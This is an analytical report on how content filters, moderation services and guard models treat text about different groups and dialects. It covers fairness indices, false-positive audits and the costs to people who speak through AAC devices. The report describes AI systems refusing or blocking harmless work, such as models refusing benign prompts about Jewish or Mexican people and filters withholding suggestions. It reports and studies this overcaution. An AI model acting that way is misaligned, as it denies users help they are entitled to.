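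For text prediction, the "users" are groups and the amounts are rates. Suppose that a predictor offers a harmless continuation 60% of the time after "People from [country] are", for each of four countries. The index is

(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)² / [4 × (0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36)] = 5.76 / 5.76 = 1

If a blocklist contains two of the countries, their rates fall to zero:

(0.6 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)² / [4 × (0.36 + 0.36 + 0 + 0)] = 1.44 / 2.88 = 0.5

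Vashishtha and colleagues calculated the index separately for harmless predictions, harmful predictions and blanks (no prediction). The table below shows why one of these figures alone is not enough. It assumes the predictor never offers anything harmful, so every case without a harmless prediction is a blank.

| Harmless predictions for the four countries | Index for harmless predictions | Index for blanks |
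|---|---:|---:|
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 60%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Undefined (0/0) | 1 |

A filter that blanks every prediction gets a perfect score for blanks, and one that leaves each country a single prediction in 100 gets a perfect score on both measures. This happens because the index ignores the total amount being shared. Jain and colleagues wanted the result to be the same whether money is counted in dollars or cents. That makes sense for dividing a fixed sum, but a filter also changes how many predictions there are to share.

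In the experiment, the blocklist improved the index of blanks for gender by blocking all contexts with gender terms, many of them harmless. The software treated men and women more equally because it withheld predictions in both cases.

The index for blanks also tends to be high because a predictor usually shows nothing. If harmless predictions appear 4% of the time for two countries and never for the other two, the index for harmless predictions is 0.5. The blank rates are then 96%, 96%, 100% and 100%, which give an index of 0.9996. This is why all the filters scored well for blanks, even the one that treated countries very differently.

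For harmful predictions, the index can fall even when a filter makes every group better off. If a predictor produces insults about each of four groups 46% of the time, the index is 1. If a filter reduces this rate to 8% for one group and zero for the others, the index drops to 0.25. A provider therefore needs to check each group's rate, especially the highest, alongside the index.

Equal rates are not always the right goal. Jain and colleagues point out that some users may be entitled to more, in which case the formula should compare what each user receives with what that user is due. A writer who has already named Dominica can reasonably expect as much help as one who has named China. But a predictor that suggested every country equally often after "The country I would love to visit is" would usually be wrong.

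### Missing countries and two religions

The blocklist scored very low on nationality for both harmless and harmful predictions because it named only some countries. Ukraine, Dominica and the Central African Republic were among the countries that lost the most harmless predictions, while China, Ivory Coast and the United States were among those that lost the fewest. Vashishtha and colleagues don't say why the list contained the countries it did.

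Adding every missing country would make treatment more equal by withholding help from everyone who names a country. Removing all the countries would restore the help but let more insults through. The index would probably rise in either case, so the provider can't use it to choose between the two repairs.

Perspective did better with religion. The unfiltered predictor made harmful predictions about "christianity" and "judaism" far more often than about other religions, and Perspective reduced both rates to about the level of the rest. For example, if the harmful rate is 40% for two religions and 10% for four others, the index is 0.67. Reducing the two high rates to 10% raises it to 1. The index improves here because the filter removes harmful predictions about the religions that had the highest rates, but people writing about those religions also see more blanks.

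### Testing current systems

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment on a current text predictor. Newer benchmarks concentrate on usefulness. In *Chat-Ghosting* (2025), Mishra, Mandal and colleagues compared methods of completing chatbot messages on trigger rate, match rate and typing saved. They did not filter offensive completions but advised anyone using their models to do so. *Router-Suggest* (2026), which completes messages about images, uses similar measures. One exception is *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025), which trains a search predictor to output a rejection marker instead of a toxic completion and treats toxicity as a critical measure.

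The nearest modern counterpart is a chatbot study, *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), which used Microsoft's commercial content filter to screen both the prompts sent to GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 and the models' responses. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe.

| What the filter checks | Useful, harmless responses | Harmful responses shown |
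|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Response only | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Prompt only | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% |

Removing harmless responses raised the harm figure for TweetEval, but it can't here because both columns are shares of all 1,250 prompts. Checking prompts blocked many good answers because the chatbots already handled most risky prompts safely. A pre-filter that stops a predictor at a sensitive word may likewise block a harmless continuation.

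The researchers also replayed 150,454 real inputs. The system blocked 0.15% of them when it checked both prompts and responses, and 0.11% when it checked only responses. A filter therefore acts far less often in everyday use than on prompts written to test it, and results from the 2023 templates may overstate everyday rates in the same way.

Hu and colleagues also tried rewriting flagged responses instead of blocking them. This raised the share of useful responses to 95.0%, while the number of harmful ones stayed at 30. But some rewrites dropped information about crisis services. Choosing and generating a rewrite also took almost half a second on average, which is acceptable in a chat but too slow for a suggestion that appears as someone types.

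Studies of chatbot refusals do compare social groups, although their two main measures don't. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and used other language models to judge the responses. How often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no relation to how often it complied with harmful ones (a correlation of −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. A provider may therefore be able to reduce both kinds of error by choosing a better model.

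Llama-3.1-8B still treated groups unequally. It refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, its highest rates for any groups. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted 41 groups into 800 templates for harmful requests. They found that three leading models of the time refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. The two studies suggest that models can protect a group better from abuse while giving less help to people who write about it. Both studies tested whole requests, however, and a model that refuses to write an essay about Mexicans may still complete a half-typed sentence about them.

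It is therefore unclear how far the 2023 figures apply to current products. The predictor was tiny by today's standards, and a stronger one would save more typing and might suggest fewer crude insults. The test covered only English, didn't distinguish between varieties of English, and left out groups defined by caste or profession. Other researchers can request the templates from Vashishtha and colleagues, but they won't be able to repeat the comparison with Perspective once Jigsaw closes the service.

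## Which groups' writing is wrongly flagged

A filter can wrongly flag a text because of the group it mentions or because of how its author writes. A filter that reacts to the word "mosque" may withhold suggestions from a Methodist describing a visit to one, but not from a Muslim writing about football. A filter that reacts to African American English withholds suggestions from people who write in it, whatever their subject. Many audits examine only texts about a group, so they don't directly show which people lose the most suggestions.

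Nobody appears to have published false-positive rates by group for a current text predictor. The closest evidence comes from moderation services and guard models, which a provider could use to screen suggestions, and from filters for training data.

### A ratio for comparing groups

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five services on texts about men, women, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people. The services were Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, the guard model Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a short moderation prompt that the company publishes. The researchers looked only at texts that should pass, and calculated for each group

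suppression ratio = false-positive rate for texts about the group / false-positive rate for all texts

If a service flags 4% of all harmless texts and 12% of harmless texts about Muslims, the ratio for Muslims is 3. A ratio of 1 means the service flags harmless texts about the group as often as harmless texts in general.

Google and Perspective return scores but not decisions, so for them the researchers divided the group's median score by the overall median. OpenAI's service returns both, and the ratio based on scores can disagree with the ratio based on flags. On longer texts about non-Christian religions, its median score was 0.57 times the overall median, but it flagged such texts 4.35 times as often as average. Most of these texts scored low, while an unusually large minority scored high enough to be flagged, and only the flags would affect what a writer sees.

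The audit used seven collections of text. Four contain about 544,000 comments, posts and short template sentences. The other three are OpenAI's own test set, film plots and summaries of television episodes, with about 24,000 mostly longer texts in all. Nobody had labelled the film plots for harm, so the researchers counted a plot as harmless if the film's age rating made it suitable for 13-year-olds. The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each service.

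| Service and measure | Comments, posts and templates | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, scores | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective, scores | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI, scores | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI, flags | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard, flags | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude, flags | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

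Perspective did best, and Proebsting and colleagues link this to Jigsaw's long work on the problem. But they could judge it only by medians, and OpenAI's results show that a median can hide a large gap in how often text is flagged.

The ratio also doesn't show how strict a service is. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that on the largest collection of comments, Claude wrongly flagged about 32% of harmless comments overall and 63% of those about white people, a ratio of 1.96. (The main text gives a higher overall rate, which can't be right, because multiplying it by the ratio for white people gives more than 100%.) OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless longer texts overall and 16% of those about men, a ratio of 5.05. Claude's ratio is lower, yet it flagged harmless comments about white people about four times as often as OpenAI's service flagged harmless texts about men.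 The ratio can't go much above 3 for a service that wrongly flags a third of all harmless texts, but it can reach 33 for one that flags 3%.

Some of the most extreme ratios in the appendix mean very little. For example, Christians have a ratio of 78 for OpenAI's flags in one collection of short television summaries, but that ratio is based on a single false positive.

### Men, white people and non-Christian religions

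That table includes men and white people, so the filters do not simply penalise disadvantaged groups. The result for men reflects more than film plots, since 384 of the 784 longer texts about men came from OpenAI's test set. On film plots alone, non-Christians had the highest ratios for both OpenAI's flags and Claude, but these ratios are based on only eight and ten false positives respectively.

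In OpenAI's test set, software assigned a text to a group if it contained a word from that group's list. The list for men includes "father" and "king" but also "incel" and several obscenities, so an obscenity could both place a text in the group and set off the filter. The researchers also ran a regression, which estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant. They found no increase in false flags from OpenAI or Claude for texts that contained slurs or slang from the lists. The obscenities therefore may not explain the result, and its cause remains unclear.

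For films, the researchers took their groups mostly from Wikipedia categories. Films "about men" include those about brothers, kings and princes. "Straight" films are American romantic comedies without an LGBT label. Claude and Llama Guard flagged texts in the straight category less often than average, perhaps because romantic comedies contain little violence.

The pattern is most consistent for non-Christian religions, a category that combines Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Buddhists and others. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, its ratio was above 1. In the regression, it was the only category that raised false flags or scores for every service. It multiplied the odds of a false flag by about 3.1 for OpenAI, 3.8 for Claude and 5.4 for Llama Guard.

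The ratio for non-Christians combines believers' ordinary messages with hostile remarks that annotators had labelled harmless, so it doesn't establish that the services stop Muslims or Jews from discussing their religion. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of the false positives from each service for each kind of text. Of the 50 comments and posts that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, 42 were political, 17 concerned religion and 23 showed bias against a named group. One suggested that Islam, not terrorists, was to blame for attacks on civilians. It counts as a false positive about a non-Christian religion because annotators had labelled it harmless, although many people would want a filter to catch it. The researchers don't report how much each kind of message contributes to the ratio.

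Violence was the most common theme among the longer texts, as one would expect from plots about murder. Llama Guard was an exception, as the researchers found no theme that might explain the flag for 34 of its 50 false positives. One of these was a summary in which a zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park.

### Disability and self-harm

Services flag texts about different groups for different reasons, which overall ratios don't show. On comments, posts and templates, texts about disability had below-average rates of false flags from OpenAI, Llama Guard and Claude. But the services were more likely to categorize these texts than others as self-harm. They were also more likely to categorize LGBT and straight texts as sexual, and non-Christian texts as hateful.

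Proebsting and colleagues attribute these links to stereotypes and to associations in the text that models learn from. Their word list for disability suggests a more specific reason, because it includes "depression", "anxiety" and "PTSD" as well as "wheelchair" and "deaf". People presumably discuss self-harm more often in connection with depression than with deafness, so a classifier can learn to treat "depression" as evidence of self-harm, much as an abuse classifier learns to treat "gay" as evidence of abuse. The audit puts all these conditions in one group, so its result doesn't show that writing about a wheelchair is also wrongly flagged.

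Such a filter can block messages like two of OpenAI's false positives. One urged someone to see a doctor about an infected wound and said that things could get better. The other discussed tattoos over old scars.

On longer texts, even the overall ratio for disability differed between services, at 2.88 for OpenAI's flags, 1.28 for Claude and 0.56 for Llama Guard.

### Training filters and guard models on web text

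Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared seven filters from both ends of a language model's development. Four are used to clean training data: the Shutterstock word list used to filter the C4 corpus, a list of slurs from Hatebase, and two classifiers called DOLMA and HateBERT. The other three are guard models. They ran all seven filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sentence mentioned a gender or nationality, or named a person whose gender and birthplace they could look up automatically.

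| System | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions | Flagged, Central American mentions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| DOLMA | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

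The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, at rates of 30.1% and 19.4% for Llama Guard 3. The paper concludes that filters remove marginalised groups from training data and then suppress them again when people use the model. But Hatebase, DOLMA and HateBERT did not flag transgender or Central American mentions more often than others.

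The very high rates for Central America probably don't come from guard models reacting to the word "Guatemalan". Shutterstock's list, which is largely sexual vocabulary, matched almost all of the Central American sentences, while the slur list matched almost none, so many of them may have come from pornographic or escort sites. The automatic lookup could also have linked a first name in an advertisement to an unrelated celebrity from the region. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many sentences either explanation would cover.

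A more general problem is that the comparison between groups uses only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged, which can distort or even reverse the result. Suppose there are 1,000 web sentences about each of two groups. Filters flag 100 sentences about group A, 50 of them because of a word list, and 20 sentences about group B, 15 because of the same list. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 50% for group A and 75% for group B. Among all sentences, it is 5% for group A and 1.5% for group B. Someone who looked only at the flagged sentences would wrongly conclude that the list flags sentences about group B more often.

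The absolute rates are also much too high for ordinary text. Each guard model flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of 257,210 sentences that no training filter had flagged. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four training filters, their rates should add up to at least 100% for each group, but they add up to only 77% for cisgender mentions, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, mostly disagreed with the filters when deciding whether to remove each of 500 sentences from a training set. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that training filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a film's lesbian character and its African American drag queen.

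These percentages are not general error rates, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are harder than average. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.46. In their written reasons, they said 41 sentences should be removed for treating sex workers as commodities, and 22 should be kept because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

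The students also judged whether text could stay in a training set, which is a different question from whether a text predictor should suggest it. They thought an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad could stay, but hardly anyone would want a predictor to suggest it in an email.

### Changing only the identity term

Web sentences about transgender people differ from those about cisgender people in many ways besides the identity term. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) removed those differences by filling each of 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) with the same seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, they asked four language models from Chinese companies to classify every sentence as hateful or not. All four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy (the average of their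 accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) across HateCheck.

To isolate the effect of the identity term, they calculated each group's excess error. For women, this is

excess error = average over templates of (error for women − average error for the other six groups)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template contributes 1. If the model also misses it for three of the other six groups, the template contributes 0.5. The researchers did this separately for hateful and harmless templates.

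A simple count of false positives overstated the differences between groups. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates that all seven groups shared, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most other combinations of model and group showed little or no gap.

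The remaining 3.6 points amount to only three or four sentences, because there were just 96 harmless templates. The test gives good evidence against a large effect of the identity term on these models' false positives, but with so few templates it could easily miss a small one.

The gap persisted with hateful sentences. Hy4 Preview missed hatred of women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hatred of other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The models also gave brief reasons for their answers. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed hatred of women but caught it for other groups. In 22 of these, its reasons described the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group.

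When a model gives different answers to sentences that differ only in the group they name, that is clear evidence of unequal treatment, even though the model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer. In a text predictor, a post-filter with this bias would block an insult about Muslims but show the same insult about women.

Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that explicitly lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for women fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition didn't list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its output sometimes included the explanation that the definition left immigrants out. Operators who write a policy for a guard model therefore need to test the policy, since naming a group may not protect it and omitting a group can increase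 misses.

### Composition effects and identity effects

A composition effect occurs when texts about one group contain more of something that a filter reacts to, such as violence, politics or reclaimed slurs. An identity effect occurs when a filter gives different results for two texts that differ only in the group they name.

A composition effect can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 30% of harmless texts with a slur and 2% of harmless texts without one, whatever group they mention. If 20% of the harmless texts about group A contain a reclaimed slur and none about group B do, the filter flags

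0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

of the texts about group A and 2% of those about group B. Replacing one group's name with the other's would never change a result, so a test with shared templates would find no gap. Group A would still lose suggestions almost four times as often.

Whether to remove composition effects from a comparison depends on its purpose. An engineer testing whether the word "Black" raises a score should remove them, but a provider measuring who loses suggestions should leave them in, because people who use reclaimed slurs are writing ordinary messages. Wang and Song say that flagging reclaimed slurs harms the people who use them, although they don't count this flagging as an identity effect.

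Proebsting and colleagues included the identity-swapped templates that Dixon and colleagues had built for Perspective, so their audit allows a rough comparison of the two designs. The first and third columns of figures cover all the comments, posts and templates.

| Service and measure | Non-Christian, whole pool | Non-Christian, templates only | LGBT, whole pool | LGBT, templates only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
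| Google, scores | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| Perspective, scores | 1.28 | 0.57 | 1.58 | 3.60 |
| OpenAI, flags | 2.19 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 3.59 |
| Llama Guard, flags | 2.05 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Claude, flags | 1.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

For every service except Google, the ratio for non-Christians is above 1 in the pool and below 1 on the templates. The names of religions alone therefore don't explain why the comments are flagged so often, and the arguments around those names probably matter more. Google's ratio is 2.16 for both non-Christians and Christians, which suggests that its service, which has a category for religion and belief, reacts to religion as a subject.

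LGBT terms show the opposite pattern for Perspective and OpenAI, with much higher ratios on the templates. These sentences are so short that little except the identity term could raise the score, so this is strong evidence of an identity effect. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, which probably helps explain why it wrongly flagged none of the harmless template sentences about men, women or disabled people. That success may not extend to longer messages, and the training evidently didn't solve the problem for LGBT terms.

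An audit of natural text can estimate how often a filter flags texts about each group if the sample resembles what people write and the labels are accurate, but it can't easily show why. Swapping identity terms in templates can show that the term causes the difference, but the resulting rates don't apply to users, whose messages rarely resemble templates such as "I am a [group]." A provider could combine the two methods by taking harmless messages that its filter had flagged, with users' consent, and changing only the identity term. If the filter no longer flags the message, the term was responsible. People would have to remove swaps that make no sense, such as a Methodist fasting for Ramadan.

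In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to older commercial services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five over-flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenge hate speech, and content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

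The same services missed hatred expressed without slurs or identity terms, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Wrongful flags and missed hatred can both come from relying on particular words, so flagging more texts about a group doesn't necessarily protect it better.

Wang and Song found smaller false-positive gaps, but they tested different companies' models on different sentences from the other study, so comparing the two doesn't show whether newer models rely less on identity terms. One model they tested, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still misclassified 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it, and did so about equally for all groups.

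### When queer writers use reclaimed slurs

A man may affectionately call himself a "fag", and a stranger may shout the word at him in much the same sentence. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could use clues about the author to tell such cases apart. They made templates from 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then inserted each of eight slurs into the templates.

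Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the sentences were harmful, two for each combination of template and slur. They gave one answer assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and another assuming the author did not. They also noted whether the text itself implied that the author was a member. The researchers could then see whether a model treated "I love being a…" differently from an insult by an outsider.

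The five models in the test tended to flag harmless sentences, and the language models did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from a member of the group. There, none had an F1 score above 0.24. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines a model's precision and recall, so it can be much lower than the share of texts the model classifies correctly. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024), a news article from the researchers' university, treats the two as the same when it describes the result as models being right less than 24% of the time in some cases. If 5 of 100 texts are harmful and a model flags those 5 along with 35 harmless ones, its precision is 12.5% and its recall is 100%. Its F1 is therefore 0.22, although it classifies 65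 of the 100 texts correctly.

The example also shows why F1 tends to be lower for members' own writing. If 50 of the 100 texts were harmful and the model caught them all while still flagging 37% of the harmless ones, its F1 would be about 0.84. F1 can therefore be lower on members' texts simply because annotators consider few of them harmful. Most of the filter's flags on these texts are still wrong, but the result doesn't prove that the model is more likely to flag harmless texts by members than by outsiders.

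The test was probably also harder because the researchers selected tweets that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had already rated highly toxic. This makes sense for studying how filters fail, but a random sample of tweets by the same people would presumably produce fewer errors.

Telling a model about the author's identity and asking it to reason step by step brought only limited improvement. In Gmail or on a phone keyboard, a filter could in principle learn from a writer's past messages that she uses a slur for herself, but the provider would then be inferring her sexuality or gender identity. A filter that judges each message separately avoids that intrusion but has less evidence.

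Some evidence extends beyond slurs. Cohen describes an earlier study by Dorn in which tweets from less represented gender groups, including non-binary users, received higher toxicity scores. Dorn and colleagues also cite a finding that a toxicity model used on New York Times comments rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Mock insults are common among drag queens, and white nationalists can write politely. A model that measures rudeness may therefore rank them this way even if it works as designed, but it would be a poor choice for a provider that wants to stop hatred.

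### Dialects in image prompts

The most recent audit of English dialects concerns software that turns written prompts into pictures. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. They then compared how three text filters treated each version.

A filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard American English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at 8.0%. One harmless prompt described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed. Its score rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the researchers rewrote it in African American English.

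OpenAI's moderation service had almost no false positives in any dialect, but it caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. By switching filters, a provider could therefore go from wrongly blocking harmless prompts in these dialects to missing more of the harmful ones than it does in standard English.

The researchers tested whether NSFW-T reacted to any unusual spelling by adding random typing errors to the standard prompts. They added enough errors to make the prompts differ from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a model that compares meaning. The errors barely changed the false-positive rate, so the filter appears to respond to features of particular dialects.

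No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, which is a serious limitation. The dialect version of the unmade-bed prompt includes "da window" and "lil' bedroom", which few people would type when asking for a photograph. The audit shows how filters treat a language model's imitation of a dialect, and the gaps may be larger or smaller for real speakers' messages.

Kim and colleagues also retrained the kind of model behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English prompts, its false-positive rates in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. With equal amounts of all six varieties, the gap disappeared, and even 1% of dialect prompts reduced it to about 0.1 points. This is encouraging for providers with little dialect data, but the test was unusually easy. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so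 the model may have learned to tell the collections apart, and its accuracy was close to 100%. A better test would use messages written by dialect speakers and labelled by people who speak the dialect.

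## Who bears the cost of filtering

An error rate counts every wrongly withheld suggestion equally, whoever was writing. But a missing word slows someone who selects letters with her eyes much more than it slows someone typing with both thumbs. Filters can also imply that there is something improper about who a person is, or discourage her from writing something that others would have wanted to read. When a filter misses abuse, the abuse harms the people it targets.

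### Extra typing

When a filter withholds a suggestion, the writer has to type the words herself. In the 2023 filter experiment, a blocklist cut the typing that the predictor saved on product reviews by about a third, but each loss is tiny for most people. Suppose a filter withholds a correct completion of ten characters. Someone who types 40 words a minute, at five characters to a word, needs three more seconds, while someone who types two words a minute needs another minute. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, cite two words a minute as an example of how slow text-based communication devices can be. If this happens 20 times a day, the faster typist loses one minute and the device user loses 20.

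### People who speak through a device

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) refers to methods that support or replace speech. Many AAC users type or select words, which a device then speaks. Some use an ordinary keyboard. Others select letters by looking at them on a screen, or operate a single switch by pressing it, blinking or puffing air. In Nomon, a single-switch system, choosing a letter or word can take several activations. Frisch and colleagues note that such methods can cause fatigue and eye strain. Ordinary speech runs at over 150 words a minute, so a conversation has often moved on by the time an AAC user finishes a sentence.

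Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, asked 12 AAC users to try live suggestions from a language model while they extended short replies, answered questions about their lives and requested assistance. Participants believed the suggestions could save them time and physical and mental effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. The study did not test filters, but a cautious filter could easily block suggestions in two of these three tasks, because answers about someone's life may mention religion, sexuality or illness, and a request for assistance may concern pain or using the toilet.

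*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users with Severe Motor Impairments* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much good predictions help people type. It describes SpeakFaster, software that uses a language model to expand heavily abbreviated sentences. Nineteen people who typed by hand needed fewer keystrokes with it, but their overall speed changed relatively little. Two people with the motor neuron disease ALS, who typed with their eyes, wrote 29–60% faster than with conventional methods. Losing that gain would reduce their speed by 22–38%. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, but it makes sense that eye typists would gain much more than hand typists, because each selection takes them so long.

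AAC users who can spell can type a word that the software withholds, but others can't. Brewster (2013), in *Saying the ‘F word … in the nicest possible way’*, describes Ralph, a man with physical and learning disabilities who communicates partly through words and phrases that other people have stored on his device. His carers first said that he should have swear words if he wanted them. When Brewster pressed them, one replied, "you wouldn't say the F word". People rather than a classifier did the filtering here, but the case shows a limit of the usual defence of filters, which is that users can type the missing word themselves, because Ralph can't.

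Jamie Preece, who doesn't read, had a similar problem before he began speaking through a device. For 36 years he relied on people to interpret his speech and gestures. In *Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), he recalls that when he called someone a bastard, with an expletive in front, the person speaking for him might say "Jamie doesn't like him". He has since built several pages of swearing into his device. Some older speech devices replaced typed expletives with euphemisms. In *External challenges for individuals who need or use AAC* (Holyfield, Light and colleagues, 2025), Preece says that everyone wanted him to start with words for "wants and needs", but he wanted to joke and talk about his feelings.

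Some of the missing vocabulary matters for safety. According to webinar slides from ISAAC (2022), the international society for AAC, many adult and teenage users have no swear words on their devices, and words about sexuality and sexual health are not readily available. People need these words to recognise and report abuse. The slides cite a 2003 study in which 45% of 40 adult AAC users had experienced crime or abuse. A strict filter for sexual content on a predictive device could make the same words hard to access, even if nobody had deliberately left them out.

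There is still little research on taboo words in AAC. Cerebral Palsy Alliance's *Exploring Taboo Language in AAC Systems* invites Australian AAC users and speech pathologists to take part in surveys by Flinders University, which doesn't appear to have published results. No one appears to have measured the harm a sensitivity classifier does to AAC users. The closest evidence is one man's experience, described in *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025). Tobias Weinberg, a researcher and full-time AAC user, trained a language model on everything he typed in face-to-face conversation over seven months.

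Before training, a standard toxicity filter removed 269 of his 19,764 messages, or 1.4%. He wanted this because he didn't trust the model to swear or make dark jokes at the right moment, and preferred to do so himself. This was a reasonable choice for someone who types about 31 words a minute on a phone. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of the 6,564 messages he wrote over the next three months, so one more missing suggestion would rarely have slowed him down much. The same filter would be much harder to live with for someone who needs a minute to type a word like "bullshit".

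Weinberg's experience also shows why AAC users may want some filtering. He usually shows people his screen as he types, so they have seen suggestions before he accepted or rejected them, and have sometimes mistaken them for his own words. The model suggested text about his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone in an academic setting. An unwanted suggestion that a phone user would ignore can therefore embarrass an AAC user in front of a colleague. AAC devices should keep some filters, but users should decide what the software may suggest, and every word should remain available by some other route.

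### Being marked as wrong

*Should AI Mimic People?* gives the most detailed account of how writing software can make people feel improper. Researchers at the University of Washington interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use such software. Each participant spent three minutes writing gossip to a best friend in Google Docs, in whatever style came naturally, and then discussed the program's corrections. The researchers also had ChatGPT continue the story in the same style.

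Participants said that a red line appeared under names common among Black people, including their own, but rarely under names they associated with white people. One woman hated the line and said it made her self-conscious about using the word. Another said that corrections made Black people feel they didn't "know how to talk properly". A third rejected the correction, saying "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". Imitating a user's style didn't solve the problem either, as one participant compared ChatGPT's version of hers to old films from the 1970s and found it almost disrespectful.

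Many participants also valued the tools, especially for professional emails. One said autocorrect helped her parents, whose first language isn't English, deal with business vendors. Another used Grammarly to sound more intelligent and said the result sounded like a white person. The same correction can therefore help someone get a job while also suggesting that her usual writing isn't good enough.

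The researchers recruited partly through the lead author's social media accounts and group chats, and many participants were graduate students, so these reactions may not be typical. More importantly for filters, the participants were reacting to corrections they could see. A missing suggestion doesn't mark a name as a mistake the way a red underline does, so this harm is probably small when a predictor silently withholds a suggestion, unless the writer notices a pattern, as programmers did when Copilot stopped at the word "gender". The harm is larger when software underlines a word, replaces it or openly refuses to help.

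### What people stop writing

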